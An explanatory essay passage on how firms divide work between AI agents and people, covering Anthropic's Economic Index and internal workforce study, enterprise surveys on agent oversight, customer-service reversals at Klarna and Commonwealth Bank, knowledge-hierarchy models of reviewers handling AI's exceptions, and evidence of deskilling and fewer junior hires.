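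Programming agents have also spread outside Anthropic. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the company reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

### "Automation" in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, which Demirer and colleagues used to test their chaining theory, covers a much wider range of work, but its "automation" label can include work that a person checked. The Index counts it as automation when someone asks for a translation and then checks every line, or has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone. Conversely, if a program sent every invoice to Claude for a second check, the Index might label the calls as validation, a kind of augmentation, even if no person saw the invoices.

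News reports have often overlooked this. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude through the API followed automation patterns. For November 2025, the Index classified 52% of Claude conversations as augmentation, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The Index doesn't measure oversight. Working on a text with Claude usually involves some, but the other 48% of conversations may have involved just as much.

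In its March report on data from February, Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation in chat than three months earlier and a sharp fall in the automation share of API use. The fall seems more likely to reflect a change in the mix of traffic than firms bringing people back into their processes. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and people often go back and forth with it. API use was still far more likely than chat to consist of direct instructions that needed little human involvement.

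Sales outreach and trading each at least doubled their share of API use over those three months. Sales outreach includes researching potential customers, filling gaps in customer records and drafting emails to people who have never dealt with the firm. In trading, Claude monitored markets, proposed investments and informed traders. When Claude proposes an investment to a trader, the trader presumably decides whether to make it. A drafted sales email could wait for a salesperson's approval or go straight to a mail program, and the Index would not show which.

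In the June 2026 report, Claude rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. More capable models explain only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet models, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Another possible reason is that people who write blog posts with a programming tool are unusually comfortable with delegating.

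Both users and Claude contributed more in conversations about better-paid work. When tasks came from the highest-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as they did for tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much text per turn.

The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 regular users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The question was about what AI could do on its own, which may be much more than firms will let it do. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

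### Interviews at 58 companies

Usage data show work from the AI provider's side. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) covers the firm's side, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. It distinguishes automation that managers introduce, experiments that employees start, and reorganisation of work around AI. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Similarly, most of the saving in Cabot Bank's exceptions department came from rearranging people's work.

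The companies included law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them were Anthropic's customers, so a firm that had tried Claude and stopped using it would not have been in the sample.

Where interviewees described a clear benefit from a use of AI, it went mostly to the firm. According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 55% of these uses raised output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and nine had reduced outsourced work such as programming, customer service and legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. So at most of these companies, AI seems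 to have taken over some steps in people's jobs but not whole jobs.

Legal drafting is an example of an AI-human-system sequence. Claude can now draft some legal documents that junior lawyers used to write. Junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together, partly so that the juniors can develop the judgement they would once have gained by writing. Joint review takes more of the lawyers' time than review by one person, so the firm gives up part of the saving to train people who can catch mistakes later.

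At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast was based on outdated assumptions. Outputs like this make long AI chains risky because they can look sound to anyone who doesn't check what went into them. A clerk who had to approve forty forecasts a day might not have been able to catch the mistake.

A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used Claude to write a program that monitors filtration rates. AI took the place of a programmer here rather than the inspector. Such a program can then run as ordinary software with no AI step, so a count of agents' actions would miss it. AI may often change office processes by writing software in this way. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying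 some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Somebody has to maintain that software, though. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out the cost.

The interviews also describe a sequence that runs from AI through software to a person. Employees complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a colleague had sent to the IT department. According to Huxiu, sending one may take seconds, while the recipient can need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. This improves the sender's time records but worsens the recipient's, so a firm that measured only the sender's step would conclude that AI had saved time.

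### Have firms tightened control?

Two surveys from the second half of 2026 seem to show firms becoming more cautious about letting AI act alone. In the better documented one, from the technology publication VentureBeat, the share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026).

The headline is broader than the question. The 56% are respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents and either already let some changes to live software go ahead on automated tests alone (32%) or were preparing to allow it within a year (24%). Those that already allowed it did so only for certain low-risk agents or changes. The 19-point fall could therefore mean that fewer organisations were planning to allow it, not that fewer were allowing it. The question was also about changes to software, so a firm could let an agent pay invoices unsupervised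 and still answer no.

VentureBeat's August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. In a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. But the respondents were readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, and the July respondents were a separate group. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. These results make a real change among VentureBeat's readers plausible, but two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend for firms in general.

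Past failures might be one reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why the answers changed. Despite this caution, the share of respondents who named human review as the area where their reliability budget would grow most barely changed, from 31% in July to 30%.

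*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports the more dramatic figure, which comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The share of "enterprises" that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter, but the figure covers only technology companies. KPMG says that for this sector it surveys senior leaders at American firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and that an earlier wave of the survey covered just over 100 leaders per sector.

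KPMG's results for all sectors changed much less. The *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the first quarter combined two answers, reporting that 44% planned to use agents from trusted suppliers or had identified high-risk uses where autonomous agents are not allowed. Cybersecurity Dive gives 43% for the high-risk uses alone. KPMG reported 49% for the third quarter.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
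|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, organisations with autonomous agents | Allow some unreviewed changes to live software, or plan to within a year | 75% (July 2026) | 56% (August 2026) |
| VentureBeat, organisations with autonomous agents | Expect to keep human approval | 20% (July 2026) | 42% (August 2026) |
| KPMG, large US technology firms | Have identified high-risk uses barred to autonomous AI | 22% | 67% (one quarter later) |
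| KPMG, US firms in all sectors | Have identified high-risk uses barred to autonomous AI | 43% (first quarter of 2026) | 49% (third quarter of 2026) |

A 45-point jump is far too large to be chance in a random sample of about 100, so the firms, the respondents or the way they understood the question changed. The technology firms' 22% is about half of what firms in all sectors had reported at the start of the year. It may have been an unusually low reading, which would exaggerate the later rise.

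Firms can also bar AI from some decisions while using it more. Between the second and third quarters, the share of KPMG's respondents building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, and confidence in their ability to manage AI risks rose from 57% to 73%. The share with systems of several agents rose from 6% to 25%, though KPMG says in one place that these firms have deployed such systems and in another that they are developing or implementing them. A firm without agents has little reason to list the decisions agents aren't allowed to make, so the lists may simply mean that agents have reached work where such decisions arise.

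EY (2026) surveyed senior executives responsible for AI and concluded in September that organisations were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were developing processes and controls for them. This is compatible with KPMG's results, because a firm can ban AI from dismissing employees and still have no record of what its agents do. EY and KPMG both sell advice on controlling AI, so they have a reason to emphasise the subject.

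Firms also cut back on AI agents because of cost. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) cites a global KPMG survey from the second quarter in which nearly half of business leaders said they had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. A cutback therefore doesn't always mean that the agents made too many mistakes.

Adoption also varies with firm size. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. KPMG's surveys of large firms therefore provide little evidence about adoption at smaller ones, such as a furniture maker.

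### Customer service

Customer service is one of the areas where firms moved work to AI early, and support with payments and bills is common in Anthropic's API data. The best-known cases of firms reversing such a move are also in customer service.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant went on handling most of the chats. Klarna had improved the route for escalation without returning to the human-system-human sequence.

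Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more completely. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union said calls were actually increasing, so the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to judge the jobs redundant, and let the employees stay.

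The bank's mistake may have been to count the calls that AI handled but not the work that was left. As at Cabot Bank, the remaining cases can take far more time than the routine ones. Neither reversal shows that AI can't do customer service, particularly since both companies used systems that are now old. They also don't show how common reversals are, because a company that dismisses staff and rehires them is more likely to get into the news than one that moves its billing questions to AI without trouble.

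### What nobody has counted

None of these studies counts how many business processes follow each of the three sequences. KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026 comes closest. When asked how they would manage the risk of agents over the next 6 to 12 months, 57% of leaders chose to have a person validate the outputs but not oversee each action or decision. That is an AI chain with a human check at the end. But the 57% is a share of leaders, not of processes, and one leader may answer for thousands of processes of every kind.

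In surveys, the word "agent" also covers very different things. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for workflows with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that cross departments or run end to end. A workflow in which a model reads an email, drafts a reply and waits for approval has several stages. An AI-system-AI sequence with no person in it could be in either group.

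Official statistics are more representative but less detailed. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025. Its survey treats technology that automates workflows or assists in decision-making as one type, so a firm whose software pays invoices on its own and a firm whose software advises the buyer would tick the same box. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, but the answers don't show whether anyone checked the output.

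AI providers can't fill the gap alone. If the furniture maker's entry agent ran on Claude and its query agent on another company's model, each provider would see half the sequence, and neither would see the accounting software that connects the two agents. Even if both agents used the same provider, their calls might be hours apart, with nothing to link them.

A firm could use its own records to measure how much of its work has moved to the new sequences. If its AI agents have their own logins, a simple query of the accounting software's log would count the invoices that no person handled. A statistical office could ask a sample of firms to run such a query every year for a few common processes, such as paying invoices or answering complaints. But unless the query also compared times, it would count a buyer who studied the supplier's emails and a buyer who clicked "approve" after two seconds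 as the same human step.

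## What do people do when AI runs most of the steps?

When AI runs most of the steps in a process, people mainly get the cases it can't finish. People divided work this way long before AI could take part. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In the *knowledge hierarchy*, a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, which keeps routine work away from experts, whose time is scarce.

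How many cases one expert can support depends on how often the workers need help and how long each request takes. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, write this as

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

where h is the share of the expert's day that one request takes, n is the number of cases that the workers handle in a day, and z is the share of cases they finish without help. A reviewer who needs 6 minutes per case can handle 80 in an eight-hour day, so h is 1/80. If AI does the workers' job and escalates 5% of its cases, one reviewer can support 1,600 cases a day. If it escalates 1%, the reviewer can support 8,000. Each further improvement adds more capacity than the last. Going from 5% to 4% adds 400 cases a day, and going from 2% to 1% adds 4,000.

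This calculation assumes that the remaining cases take no longer than the ones AI has learned to finish, which is unlikely. Suppose the hardest fifth of the escalated cases always took 15 minutes each. If AI learns to finish the other four fifths, the reviewer can handle only 32 escalated cases a day. Capacity then doubles to 3,200 cases instead of rising fivefold.

It also assumes that the reviewer is busy every minute. When cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is 6 × u / (1 − u) minutes, a standard result from queueing theory, where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. At 80% the wait is 24 minutes, and at 95% it is almost two hours. A firm that wants answers within half an hour on average should therefore plan for about 64 reviews a day rather than 80, which means 1,280 cases at a 5% escalation rate.

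### AI as a worker and as an expert

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model. People differ in the share of problems they can solve, and anyone who knows more can solve everything someone who knows less can. AI has a fixed level of knowledge, but firms can run many copies of it. It can work at the bottom of the hierarchy, like the query agent that passes difficult prices to the buyer, or at the top, like a system that a clerk consults when stuck. The results depend on how much the AI knows and whether it can do routine work on its own.

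| Kind of AI | Effect on people's work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows about as much as the workers | Some workers move up to solving hard problems | The most knowledgeable; the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
| Works alone, knows about as much as the experts | Some experts move down to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable, but not people who know about as much as the AI |
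| Can only give advice | The least knowledgeable ask AI instead of a person | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

Total output is higher when AI can work alone, but more of the benefit goes to people who already know the most. In the first row, the people who remain workers also get worse help, because the best experts spend their time on problems that AI passes up to them. Ide and Talamàs cite 2024 research on investment banks, where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did work that used to involve the juniors.

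The model also gives a formula for the pay of an expert who handles AI's hard cases. If the expert can solve a share z of all problems and the AI a share a,

pay = (1/h) × (z − a) / (1 − a)

The second fraction is the share of the AI's unsolved problems that the expert can solve. Suppose an expert can solve 97 problems out of 100. If AI solves 40, the expert can solve 57 of the other 60, or 95%. If AI improves and solves 85, the expert can solve 12 of the other 15, or 80%. The expert now supports four times as many AI workers but earns about a sixth less, because better AI costs more to rent and the expert spends more time on problems that nobody can solve. The most knowledgeable people still earn more than they would without AI. If AI could solve every problem, even they would be worse off.

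In the main version of the model, nobody loses their job because there is always more work than people and AI can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a world with so much computing power that the work runs out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle the work the AI can't do. The model doesn't determine which version is closer to reality, though this question matters more to most workers than the differences in the table.

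People and AI also tend to know different things. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models this by giving each problem two parts that require different knowledge. Suppose a price query requires understanding the documents and knowing what somebody promised a customer or supplier. The AI can handle the documents in 90% of queries and the promises in 40%, while the buyer can handle the documents in 40% and the promises in 90%. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, each alone can solve 36% of the queries (0.9 × 0.4), but together they can solve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if each handles the part they are better at. So a reviewer who knows less than the AI overall can still be worth consulting, if the process lets the reviewer add what the AI is missing.

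### Attention at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a firm where AI does much of the work is Anthropic's study of itself. Wilmers and colleagues examined the company's employment records, AI usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and managers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a summary from Tencent's technology news service.

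Few firms would give researchers this much access, but Anthropic is not a typical firm. It makes and sells the agents its staff use, and more than half of its employees have technical jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing. The Guardian also noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. The findings are best read as evidence of what can happen in a firm that uses agents for nearly everything.

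Agents across the whole company worked six hours for every employee hour in August 2026. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). These ratios measure time, not output. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) points out that the hours add up across agents, so three agents that each work for an hour count as three hours.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the adopters went on to add much more code. Engineers later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code that people had written. But the engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone might adopt them when starting a large project because there is a lot of code to write, so some of the increase may have come from the project rather than the agents.

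Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person's input. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether this idle time matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so the wait is harmless unless it delays a customer or puts a deadline at risk.

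A more serious limit is how much people can read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees in each department would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists some of the results.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
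| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Much of this text is probably notes and code that nobody needs to read in full. But reading is the quickest part of a check, and an accountant comparing each figure with its source would need far more than 43 hours.

Employees manage the flow of agents' output instead of reading it. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing specifications for groups of agents, building tools that show what the agents are doing, and having one agent review another's output. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, though this doesn't measure its share of working time. The share of sessions was highest, at 29%, among staff who run the company's computing infrastructure.

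Some of this work exists because agents are bad at judging what deserves attention. One engineer compared them to children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to an older finding in automation research, that a machine can't time its requests well unless it has some information about what the person is doing. Another engineer set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests. In Garicano's terms, this adds a layer to the hierarchy, which saves the engineer's time. But if the sorting agent mistakes an urgent request for a trivial one, the engineer may never hear about it.

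Some employees moved from doing a task to specifying and testing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a team that wrote short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team began having AI write these texts, and its members switched to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its answers. Across the company, people with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in a given month of 2025.

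#### Fewer junior hires

The share of juniors among new technical employees fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey reported by 腾讯科技, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Managers placed more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on specialist knowledge.

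These are shares of a company that was growing fast. Anthropic tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026). If all these figures cover the same period, the number of junior technical employees rose by roughly 80%, much more slowly than the number of other employees. A firm that isn't growing could reach the same shares only by hiring very few juniors or letting some go.

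Evidence from the wider economy supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Fortune (2025) describes a Stanford study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI. TechInformed reports that earlier work by two of the Anthropic study's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment in such jobs, and only tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25. Slower hiring may not show up in unemployment figures for an occupation if the young people who would have joined it find other work or stay in education.

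### Harder cases and fewer easy ones

Whether the work that remains is better or worse depends on which tasks AI takes. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two American occupations that both looked easy to computerise forty years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. The clerks' wages rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required training, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13%, while their numbers rose by 175% because many more people could now do the job.

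Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. They used the specialised vocabulary in descriptions of an occupation's tasks as a rough proxy for expertise, and all the data predate language models.

An AI-human-system sequence can make a job require more skill or less. If the furniture maker's query agent settles the simple price differences and leaves the disputes to the buyer, the buyer's job becomes more like the accounting clerk's. If the agent investigates every difference and the buyer only clicks "accept", the firm could soon give that task to someone with lower pay. The firm would save on wages, but the new person would be less able to notice a wrong price, so the check would lose much of its value.

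The first kind of job is better paid but can be more tiring. Suppose that 95 of every 100 invoices take a clerk 2 minutes each and the other 5 take 20 minutes each. A clerk who handles both kinds processes about 166 invoices a day and spends about a third of the day on the 8 hard ones. If AI takes the routine invoices, the firm needs about a third as many clerks, and each handles 24 hard invoices a day with no easy ones in between. In the O-ring model, people use the time that automation frees to do their remaining tasks better, but they can't do that if the firm fills all of that time with more hard invoices.

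A manager who keeps the old speed target for the new job makes this worse. Before the change, the clerk averaged just under 3 minutes per invoice. If the manager expects the clerk to handle hard cases nearly that fast, the clerk will approve them without investigating.

There is little direct evidence on workload and stress. In Anthropic's April survey, 27% of respondents said that Claude had made them more efficient, and 20% said that their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to IT之家. In interviews, some employees described constant pressure to work as fast as possible and to use Claude for everything, but it is unclear how many feel this way. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of that comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. A company that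 is tripling in size and launching new models would probably be stressful to work at even without agents.

### Where the next reviewers come from

A buyer who can spot a wrong price has usually handled hundreds of ordinary prices first. If AI handles the ordinary ones, new buyers don't get that practice, and experienced buyers get less of it.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about factories and power stations, describes how designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. Operators have to take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal running, but they have had little recent practice. Bainbridge also noted that automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.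 Operators can't make up for the lack of practice by watching, because even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens.

One of the clearest recent signs that experts lose skills when they work with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so a few months of working with AI may have been enough to weaken a skill they had practised for years. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the drop.

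Using AI may also make it harder to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. People who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had let it write the code. The test came straight after a short exercise, so it doesn't measure how the two groups would compare after a year in a job.

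In a December 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic reports that some engineers feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Some also had fewer opportunities for mentoring because people now asked Claude before they asked a colleague. This is close to what Ide and Talamàs expect when AI takes over routine work and junior staff see less of the best experts. Their model can't show the long-term damage, though, because each person's knowledge in it is fixed, so nobody becomes an expert by working.

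Hochstein concludes that if the software industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A firm that needs 100 reviewers, each of whom stays for 20 years, has to replace five a year. If training takes four years, it needs 20 trainees at any time. Trainees used to pay for themselves by doing routine work. Once AI does that work, they are mostly a cost, and a competitor can hire them as soon as they are useful. Anthropic can hire senior people whom other companies trained, but not every company can do that.

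The shortage would matter less if AI could soon handle the exceptions as well, and a firm might reasonably bet on that given how fast AI has improved. But a firm that needs reviewers and hasn't trained them will have to wait years to train them or compete for the few experts left, which is worse than wasting some salaries on reviewers it turns out not to need.

One response is to train juniors by having them review AI's drafts with seniors, but this takes more of the seniors' time. If explaining each decision to a junior lengthens a review from 6 minutes to 9, the senior handles 53 cases a day instead of 80. At a 5% escalation rate, that supports about 1,070 total cases a day instead of 1,600, so the firm loses a third of its most experienced reviewer's capacity. The junior also sees only finished drafts, and criticising a draft may not teach everything that writing one does.

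Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. An office can do this more easily than a power station. Each day, the furniture maker could pick 32 of the 1,600 cases at random, hide the AI's answers and give the cases to a trainee. At 10 minutes each, they would take a little over five hours. Where the trainee and the AI disagreed, a senior buyer would review the case and find either a mistake the trainee could learn from or an AI mistake that nobody had noticed.
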